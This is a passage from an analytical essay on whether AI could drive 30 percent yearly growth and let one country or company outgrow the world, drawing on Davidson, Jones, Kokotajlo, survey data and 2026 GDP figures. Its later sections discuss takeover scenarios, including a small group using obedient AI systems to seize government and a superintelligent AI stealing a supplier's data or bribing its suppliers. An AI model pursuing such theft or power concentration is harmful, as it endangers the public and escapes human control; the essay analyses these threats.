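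Jones accepts that growth accelerated. American income per person is now about 100 times the level at which people starve. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years, so income cannot have grown that fast for much longer than that. But growth may have stayed near zero for most of history and then jumped once, in the nineteenth century, which would leave no long trend to extend. The data from before 1800 are too poor to show whether this happened.

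Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3 percent growth, since growth had risen by only 0.3 percentage points until then. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which would exclude rates close to zero. His reply is a sound objection to dismissing 30 percent growth because it has never happened, but one past case doesn't make another tenfold rise likely.

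Jones also considered what growth of 30 percent a year would require. People would be about 700 times richer after 25 years (he rounds up to 1,000), which is at least seven times the whole improvement from near-starvation to the present American standard of living. Companies would have to replace their equipment again and again, and the owners and workers who lost out would try to stop them. Most people already live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technology, where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of the level in the richest countries, and sometimes a hundredth.

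Davidson thought some paths to rapid growth would meet less resistance. Some people consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while the world average is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would increase output per person a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent. AI could also supply unlimited medical advice, legal work and teaching with little new construction. The consumption example is less convincing, because rich people spend much of their money on well-located land and other people's time, and machines cannot easily provide more of either.

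The two men disagree less about what would happen if machines could do all human work. In an interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones accepted that robots with human physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth". Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth.

### The fastest growth in single countries

China, Japan and South Korea all grew fast while catching up with richer countries, and China's growth briefly peaked at 15 percent. All three could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so a similar rate would be harder to reach globally.

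Wartime mobilisation has produced faster growth for shorter periods. According to the American national accounts, real GDP grew by about 18 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, as the government put unemployed people and idle factories to work on military production. Output rose by 64 percent in those three years, whereas growth of 30 percent a year would have raised it by 120 percent. The increase depended on unused labour and factories that could be brought into use only once, and output fell in 1945 and 1946.

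These episodes show that a large economy can reorganise itself quickly when it has reserves to draw on. AI could provide a new kind of reserve, workers that the economy can build, so the records are not an upper limit. But to match the strong claim, growth would have to be two-thirds faster than even the wartime record and last much longer. The best long peacetime period in the United States since the Second World War was far slower, with growth averaging 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

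### American growth and AI investment in 2026

American GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). This is the growth that four quarters at the same pace would produce, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself. The annualised rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. The government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Quarterly growth is therefore too erratic, and too uncertain when first published, to reveal a small acceleration.

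The influence of AI is clearer in investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that spending grew at a rate of 37.4 percent on computers and related equipment and 9.6 percent on software. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) gives a revised rate of 21.8 percent for all business equipment. These figures measure what companies spend on building AI systems, not how much the systems later produce.

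AI investment also adds less to GDP than it appears to, because some of it is spent on imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $6 billion because the chips were made abroad, so American GDP rises by only $4 billion. Rainey notes that a surge in imports of AI-related goods held back growth in the third quarter.

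Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimated in February that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025 and would add a similar amount in 2026. This consultancy's estimate is smaller than the 0.9-point revision to third-quarter growth. AI's contribution is also hard to define. The Standard reports that richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market, accounted for much of consumer spending. Some of that spending would probably disappear if investors lost confidence in AI companies. But Rainey says that data centre investment displaced home building, so some of the AI spending may have replaced other investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall in housing to high mortgage rates.

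### Productivity and firms' use of AI

If AI lets people produce more, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise. Unlike TFP, it also rises when workers have more machines. US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The increase over a full year is more reliable, and it was 2.1 percent according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

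Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all the increase. The Tribune also reports that workers' share of business output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would lower that share, but so could weaker bargaining power or higher profit margins.

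China's official statistics show no such acceleration either. They report growth of about 5 percent in both 2023 and 2024, half the pace of the country's fastest decades.

The effect is still small partly because most American firms don't use AI. In July 2026, about 22 percent did, up from 18 percent eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question. A firm counts as a user even if it only drafts a few emails with a chatbot.

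Where firms do use AI heavily, more work has not always produced much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Each release therefore involved about twice as much coding activity as before. The extra work could have gone into better software, but downloads didn't rise to match. An analyst should check whether customers received more or better products before treating faster coding as economic growth.

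### Why GDP can miss gains whose prices collapse

AI could be producing a lot even if GDP grows slowly. GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it, and that amount can fall even as they use much more of the product. Benjamin Jones cites an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine in 2018. Farming once made up about half of American GDP and now makes up a couple of percent, because food became so cheap. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades without raising the growth rate of the whole economy.

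A product's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. Suppose an AI service makes up 2 percent of the economy and its real output doubles every year. In the first year it adds about 2 percentage points to growth. If its price falls by 60 percent a year, spending on it falls by 20 percent a year, even though people use twice as much. After five years its share is below 0.7 percent, and doubling its output adds less than 0.7 points.

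Statisticians also have to decide whether a cheap new product is the same as the expensive one it replaces. Suppose a patient who used to pay $100 for a medical consultation gets equally good advice from an AI system for $1 and spends the other $99 on something else. The patient receives the same things however statisticians classify the two consultations, but measured real output rises from $100 to $199 if they count them as the same service and stays at $100 if they don't.

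Better statistics would solve only part of the problem, because weak links also cause products to shrink as a share of GDP when they become cheap. Doubling corn production today would do little for most Americans. But a government that wants to know how many drones or computer chips a rival could make should look at physical production rather than GDP.

Very advanced AI could make GDP an even worse measure. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth would come from better and entirely new goods, which are hard to compare with old ones. Basil Halperin expected people to work much less once everything was cheap, and GDP does not count extra leisure.

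### What economists and other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute survey mentioned earlier, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is the most detailed. It asked respondents to forecast yearly growth in real American GDP, first under their own expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts and a range for each. The typical respondent saw a 10 percent chance of growth below the low end of the range and a 10 percent chance of growth above the high end.

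| Group | Own expectations for 2045–49 | Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | Range under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy) | 2.5–3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.5–3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' high forecast is less than a third of the 30 percent threshold. Yet in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any factory. The scenario counts a capability only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do. In most of the growth models described earlier, such machines would raise growth much more, even if a fair number of tasks stayed slow.

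The economists said they expect less growth because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and because of shortages of power stations and chips, ageing populations and political conflict. These objections are reasonable, and Binder's estimates of how long factories and power stations take to build support some of them. Several economists also pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. That repeats the historical evidence already discussed, so an analyst should not count it twice.

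The survey has weaknesses too. The institute paid experts $100 an hour to take part, but only 147 of the 4,866 it invited, or 3 percent, completed the survey. It adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location but could not adjust for an unusual interest in AI. Some respondents forecast growth well above 10 percent, but the institute capped extreme values at that level when it combined the forecasts into a single distribution. The combined distribution therefore cannot show how much probability they gave to 30 percent.

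Most official and private forecasts are lower still. Of nine that the institute compared for 2025–29, eight put American growth between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. Two forecasts for 2045–49 were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a scenario in 2025 in which AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035.

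Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas considered much more extreme outcomes. According to Blockworks, their scenarios for GDP per person include a benign "technological singularity", in which machines become able to produce everything. The researchers evidently consider this possibility worth describing, but we can't infer from its inclusion how likely they think it is.

Older surveys used different definitions. In 2023, the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect world growth over the next decade. An increase to between 4 and 6 percent was the choice of 64 percent of them, though many commented that they expected less. Davidson's 2021 report used a survey about growth in GDP per person up to 2100. The average forecast was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance to average growth below 5 percent. The organisers showed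 the experts growth rates for the twentieth century but told them nothing about the longer acceleration in growth or about AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

### The argument from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour could reveal expectations that surveys miss. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. They define this as AI that either raises world GDP growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die have no reason to save. Both groups save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up.

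The simplest version of the argument is

r = p + m + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- p is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting.
- m is the yearly chance of extinction.
- θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.
- g is growth of consumption per person.

If p is 1 percent, m is zero and θ is 1, the interest rate is about 3 percent when growth is 2 percent and about 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. A long-term bond covers both ordinary and explosive years, so its rate lies between the two. If investors are unsure whether explosive growth will happen, the rate also depends on how likely they think it is. The table assumes 20 years of growth at 2 percent, followed by ten years at either 2 or 30 percent.

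| Probability that investors give to the ten explosive years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth raises the rate by only a third of a percentage point, and news about inflation or government borrowing can easily have a larger effect. The rise is small because the bond remains valuable in the more likely future, where growth stays ordinary and people still need the money. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they consider it very unlikely.

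In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. The paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and with surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. None of those economies grew at close to 30 percent a year over such long periods, so applying the link to explosive growth extends it far beyond the evidence.

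Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less to a richer person. But if investors expected AI to create something they badly wanted, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford it.

The economist Caleb Maresca challenges the argument with a model in which people own different amounts of wealth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that growth could rise from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. In an earlier model of his, interest rates rose to as much as 16 percent because people competed for the wealth that would give them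 control of AI labour. According to Blockworks, he says the two papers describe the extremes of what is theoretically possible.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Contrary to the simple prediction, long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

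In the standard model with θ at 2, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. It could also mean that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless wealth, by about 0.098 points. Neither is what most people would expect from good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data cannot show what kind of change investors expect.

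Interest rates could fall even as growth expectations rise, for several reasons. If AI mainly enriches people who save much of their income, more money flows into safe bonds. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether lower rates mean that investors expect less growth, and suggests that good news about AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. A fall or rise in rates after a model release therefore does not settle whether AI will cause explosive growth.

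### Early signs of growth near 30 percent

An economy would have to build an enormous number of machines to grow by 30 percent a year. According to the calculation in the second section, it would need either to invest far more than the fifth of output invested today or to build machines that pay for themselves within about six months.

A sustained rise in total investment from about 20 percent of output towards 40 percent would be strong evidence, much stronger than a boom in one industry. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that American data centre construction reached a record yearly rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier. That is only about a third of one percent of GDP, excluding the chips inside the buildings. It would have to double about six more times to reach a fifth of today's GDP.

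**Electricity.** In Binder's simulation of the build-out, electricity generation grows by about 19 percent a year at first and then by about 41 percent. World electricity use has recently grown by a few percent a year. Rapid growth in demand from mines, steelworks and factories would indicate that the whole industrial economy was expanding, whereas growth from data centres alone would indicate an AI boom.

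A shorter payback time would be the most informative of these signs, because companies can invest heavily on hopes that later prove wrong. The Standard reports a recent fall in AI-related share prices and warnings that investment could slow as investors question the value of AI companies. An analyst should compare the full cost of new robots and data centres with what they earn from customers outside the AI industry, since AI companies buying from one another can make returns look higher than they are.

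If a machine paid for itself in six months, it would earn far more than any ordinary loan costs, so companies would compete to borrow and real interest rates would probably rise. The most useful measure is the yield on long-term inflation-linked bonds. Short-term rates can rise for unrelated reasons, and economists already expected the Federal Reserve to raise them in December 2026 to fight inflation. In Maresca's model, returns on company shares and machines can soar while safe bond yields stay low, so an analyst should track both.

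## Calculating how far a faster-growing country pulls ahead

If one country started growing by 30 percent a year, its lead over other countries would depend on how fast they grew. They might keep growing at their old rate, follow the same path some years later, or speed up by an amount that depends on their size. The calculated lead differs enormously between these assumptions.

### Different steady rates

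Suppose a country produces 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 25 to 75, or one third, and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 = 1.262 each year. The country produces half of world output when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.262 = 4.7 years. In general,

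years = ln(final ratio / starting ratio) / ln((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))

where g₁ is the leader's growth rate and g₂ is everyone else's. A 90 percent share is a ratio of 9, and a 99 percent share is a ratio of 99.

| Starting share | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
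| 25% | 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 | 71.1 |
| 15% | 30% | 3% | 7.5 | 16.9 | 27.2 |
| 5% | 30% | 3% | 12.6 | 22.1 | 32.4 |

A country's starting size matters far less than how fast the others grow. A country with 5 percent of world output reaches 99 percent only eight years later than one with 25 percent, but if the others grow 20 percent a year, the leader takes about three times as long to get there. The 15 percent row is close to the American share at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

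The calculation also assumes that the leader's fast growth lasts. Over 24.5 years at 30 percent, its output rises about 600-fold. If AI instead brought a one-time tenfold gain, the leader would reach 72 percent of world output after about nine years and then return to ordinary growth. Once the other countries had made the same tenfold gain, its share would fall back to 25 percent.

The calculation assumes that other countries keep growing at 3 percent a year, which is doubtful. While one economy grew 600-fold over 25 years, the others would have to neither copy its machines nor earn much from trading with it.

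### The same path, some years later

Now suppose the others do copy the leader and follow exactly the same growth path after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage is then the factor by which it grew during the delay. With a one-year delay and steady growth of 30 percent a year, that factor is 1.3, and it is still 1.3 after fifty years. It increases only while growth is accelerating. If growth rises to 100 percent a year, the factor becomes 2, and if output doubles every month, it becomes about 4,100.

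The same reasoning gives a simple model of what late adoption would cost poorer countries. When growth rises from an old rate to a new one, first in the leading country and D years later in the follower, the gap between them widens by

((1 + new rate) / (1 + old rate))^D

The table assumes an old rate of 3 percent.

| New growth rate | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
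| 10% | 1.07 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 15% | 1.12 times | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 30% | 1.26 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 1.9 times | 28 times | 760 times |

A ten-year delay eventually widens the gap about tenfold, whether growth takes five years or thirty to rise from 3 to 30 percent a year.

Delays of that length are plausible because low wages make automation less attractive. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. A firm that pays each worker $50,000 a year might consider buying one, but a firm that pays $5,000 will wait until the robot costs a tenth as much. If the cost halves every three years, the wait is 3 × log₂ 10, or about ten years. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity would make it longer.

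The model still understates how far followers can fall behind, because it assumes that they all eventually follow the leader's path. Many countries never fully adopted the technologies of the last two centuries. Rough estimates based on the Maddison Project's historical data put British income per person at about five times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today.

A follower can also shorten its delay, as Japan and China did, but only by growing faster than the leader. To cut a ten-year delay to five over a decade, it would have to achieve in ten years the growth that took the leader fifteen. If the leader grew by 30 percent a year, the follower would have to grow by about 48 percent.

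### When bigger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world uses a third assumption. It relies on the feedback described earlier, in which output pays for more machine labour. Davidson first imagines countries that neither trade nor copy one another, so that each country's growth depends on its own output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and t is time in years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. If k is 0.003, an economy with an output of 100 starts out growing at 30 percent a year, and one with an output of 80 at 24 percent.

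| Year | Output of A | Growth rate of A | Output of B | Growth rate of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 80 | 24% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 143 | 43% | 105 | 32% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 250 | 75% | 154 | 46% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300% | 286 | 86% | 3.50 |

Four months into the fourth year, A's output reaches infinity while B's is only 400. Yet B is never more than ten months behind, because B takes ten months to grow from 80 to 100 and then follows the same path A did. This calculation is the same as the second, except that growth never stops accelerating.

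Suppose instead that neither economy can grow beyond 10,000. When A reaches that limit, it is 26 times the size of B. Ten months later, B reaches it too and the two are equal. A large lead under hyperbolic growth can therefore be brief, and A would have to use those ten months to make its lead permanent.

Davidson illustrates the argument with a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At 3 percent growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is ahead by seven doublings. Its economy is then 128 times larger and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

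This assumes that a larger economy is further along the path, which is often wrong. In the eighteenth century, China and India both had far larger economies than Britain, but Britain industrialised first. If B in the example had equally good technology and so also started at 30 percent growth, A would stay 1.25 times B's size however fast both grew.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

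Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, growth depends on their combined output, so bigger trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones. If A and B in the example pooled their resources, both would start at 54 percent a year and neither would pull ahead.

The objection holds against a leader with a quarter of world output. With the same k, an economy of 25 that cuts itself off starts at 7.5 percent growth, while the other 75, trading among themselves, start at 22.5 percent. After four years the country produces about 36 and the others 750, so the country's share has fallen from 25 percent to less than 5 percent. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. A country above that level could still trade, and it could insist on terms that preserved its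 lead because it would outgrow the rest even without a deal.

The example assumes that everyone gets advanced AI at the same time. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output through an early lead, or by forming a bloc with its allies. He puts the shares at 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. The total is 50.5 percent, so losing any one member would end the majority unless others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, joined. At purchasing power parity, the same group produces well under half.

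### Whether Britain's rise is a useful comparison

Davidson uses Britain's history to argue that one country might produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. American output is now one third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce about 73 percent of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from 20 percent to 67 percent.

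The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. Britain did not begin to industrialise until the eighteenth century. Angus Maddison estimated its share of world output at about 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, a threefold rise. A threefold rise in the American ratio would bring the United States to 50 percent, the level at which Davidson's argument begins to apply. The same rise in China's ratio would bring China to 43 percent.

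Britain's share also never came close to half. It fell once other countries industrialised and is now about 3 percent. The precedent therefore supports a large gain for the first country to adopt a new technology, but it is not an example of a lead that kept growing. In Davidson's favour, Britain's growth was limited by its population, and an economy that could build robot workers would not have that limit.

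### What it would cost to cut off trade

A country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world on its own would also have to do without foreign suppliers. No country makes advanced chips by itself. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Forethought accepts that a sudden break would be very costly and considers a case in which output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere. Because every country would shrink by the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards.

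The damage would last longer if growth were slower. An economy that had lost two thirds of its output would take more than four years to recover if it grew 30 percent a year, but 11 days if it doubled every week. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a short setback in return for permanent dominance, and he considers a gradual separation more likely than a sudden one.

Assuming equal losses simplifies the calculation, but the leader could lose more. Suppose it has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of its own output, while the others lose one-third of theirs. Its share drops to 43 percent, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. Which side loses more depends on the weak links described earlier. Before cutting off trade, a government would need to know which essential goods it could not make and how quickly it could learn to make them.

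### Copying, and the effort it would take to stop it

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader, studying finished technologies that the leader had to discover. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also buy access to a model and train another on its output, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

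Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. AI provides thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI might be to direct workers in an existing German factory as they build robots. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American companies have a large lead in AI. Output from the German factory would count towards German GDP whoever owned the robots, so an analyst has to decide whether to measure a national lead by where production happens or by who owns it.

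Selling technology abroad can make the leading country richer while shrinking its lead. Suppose the leader and the rest of the world each produce 100 units, and a sale of technology adds 10 to the leader's output and 30 to everyone else's. The leader is 10 percent richer, but its share of world output falls from 50 to 46 percent. A company would make the sale, and so would a government that wanted its citizens to be as rich as possible. A government would forbid it only if it cared more about the country's share of world output than about its income.

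Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He isn't sure any country would make that effort, since it would mean giving up income and excluding friendly democracies. He considers two ways it might happen. The United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade.

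### Whether AI research would be easier to keep secret

In the comments on the essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would become easier once AI did the research. People sell, leak and steal technology at human speed. If AI made progress 100 times faster, a rival that took a year to reverse-engineer and copy a new product would end up with the equivalent of century-old technology. There would also be fewer people to bribe or recruit, because no human would need to know how the technology worked. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

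Davidson answered that the follower would have AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. The remaining disagreement was about how good the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo expected AI that was six months behind to be far too weak to keep up, and Davidson accepted that this was plausible during a very fast software intelligence explosion. But Davidson expected software progress to slow eventually, which would let the follower get AI almost as good as the leader's, possibly with years of factory building still to come.

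The speed of factory building therefore matters more than the speed of research. If factories and robots double every year, as several of the earlier estimates suggest, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times as much physical capital as it would otherwise have. If they double every month, the same lead gives it 64 times as much.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of a few years could be enough even if AI progress sped up gradually. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year and the company still has 300 secrets, its lead shrinks to less than four months. It would need 3,000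 secrets to stay three years ahead.

He compared two companies that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks. So secrecy protects the leader's lead only if the leader makes a large share of all progress itself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that 30 percent of the strategically important research would probably be enough, but offers no calculation for that figure.

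The correction weakens the argument if many companies and countries advance together. It matters less in the situation Kokotajlo described in the comments, where the leader's AI makes nearly all the discoveries.

### Whether the winners would split

The same argument could also apply within the winning bloc. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc.

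Davidson gives four reasons they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together. Members could use AI to make binding promises not to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop one part from breaking away. He finds the shared-ideology and single-country reasons most convincing.

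The fourth reason doesn't help an alliance, and the American alliance is especially vulnerable. The United States produces 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percent, so it would need almost no partners to repeat the process against its own allies. Japan or Canada would have to trust that a shared belief in democracy would outlast the economic reason for the alliance.

### The White House paper on a second great divergence

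Analysts can use the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) to check whether the American government is making the kind of effort that Davidson describes. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper raises the question of whether AI will cause a second such divergence, but doesn't answer it directly. It covers only AI that can do some but not all human work, and leaves AGI for further study.

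The paper's table of estimates of how much AI will raise output ranges from about 1 percent to 45 percent. Even if American output rose by 45 percent and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise only from 25 to 33 percent, far from dominance. Hanson's figure of 45 percent in the table is a yearly growth rate, not a one-time gain. A note under the table explains this, but a reader who copies only the numbers could miss it.

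The Council of Economic Advisers also reports that AI investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This figure reflects what companies spend on building AI, so it does not rule out the lowest estimates of what AI will add to productivity, although the Council suggests that it does.

The comparison between countries is more informative. The American lead is large in inputs, smaller in the quality of models and smallest in use:

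| Measure | Position of the United States |
|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion, compared with $9 billion in China |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | About 74% of the world total |
| Large AI systems, 2024 | 154 of 331 |
| Lead over the seventh-ranked country's best model | 11 months |
| Share of ChatGPT traffic | 19% |

The first two rows probably overstate the lead. The private investment figures leave out the estimated $56 billion that China's government spent on AI in 2025, and the computing data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The last two rows fit Davidson's expectation that other countries would use American AI widely and build similar models soon afterwards.

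The paper's account of American policy supports the same conclusion. The government wants to lead through "technology exports", faster construction and deregulation. The European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia. The United States restricts chip sales to China in order to slow it, but sells to almost everyone else. This policy could help a bloc of allies outgrow China, but it makes it harder for the United States to pull ahead of the rest of the bloc.

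### Resources in space

A leader could also try to make a temporary advantage permanent. In the hyperbolic example, B caught up because both economies eventually reached the same limit. Forethought suggests that the leader could raise its own limit by taking unclaimed resources, especially solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could have up to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

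Davidson separates two versions of the argument about space resources. In the first, countries claim resources in proportion to their output, so a country with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of the resources. It would keep that share after technology stopped improving, when its rivals would otherwise have caught up. This would only preserve an existing lead. In the second, the first country to arrive takes nearly everything, so a country with 60 percent of world output might get more than 90 percent of the resources. Davidson finds the second version plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it is right.

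Both versions are limited by how long the growth takes. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which takes 79 years at 30 percent growth and 30 years if output doubles every year. A rival ten months or even ten years behind would have plenty of time to send its own spacecraft, unless the leader had already claimed the best positions or was willing to stop it. Davidson also presents economic growth as a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space.

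### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

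Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly output. No company could buy half of that, so to own half the world's capital it would have to build about as much again. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots and keeps its monopoly for nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with 1 × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, which is more than the $400 trillion it needs. If its capital doubles once a year, its monopoly has to last more than eight and a half years.

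For the company's capital to double every month, all of it together would have to earn back its cost in about six weeks, even if the company reinvested everything and nothing wore out. That is as fast as Binder's single robot without its factory. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expects capital to double only about once a year just after AGI arrives. He later revised the essay to say that the relevant moment is the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI, and that monthly doubling is therefore more plausible than he first thought.

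A company would find it easier than a country to refuse deals that helped its rivals, because one management controls all its sales. But it would also need the government not to intervene, despite the government's strong security reasons for intervening. In the comments, Davidson added that suppliers might demand a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, could refuse to cooperate, wait six months and sell its machines to the second company instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, stealing its data or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because companies like ASML keep their most valuable knowledge on isolated computers and in employees' heads. He also expected rebuilding the machines from suppliers' parts to take many months.

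## Modelling whether a first mover's lead shrinks or widens

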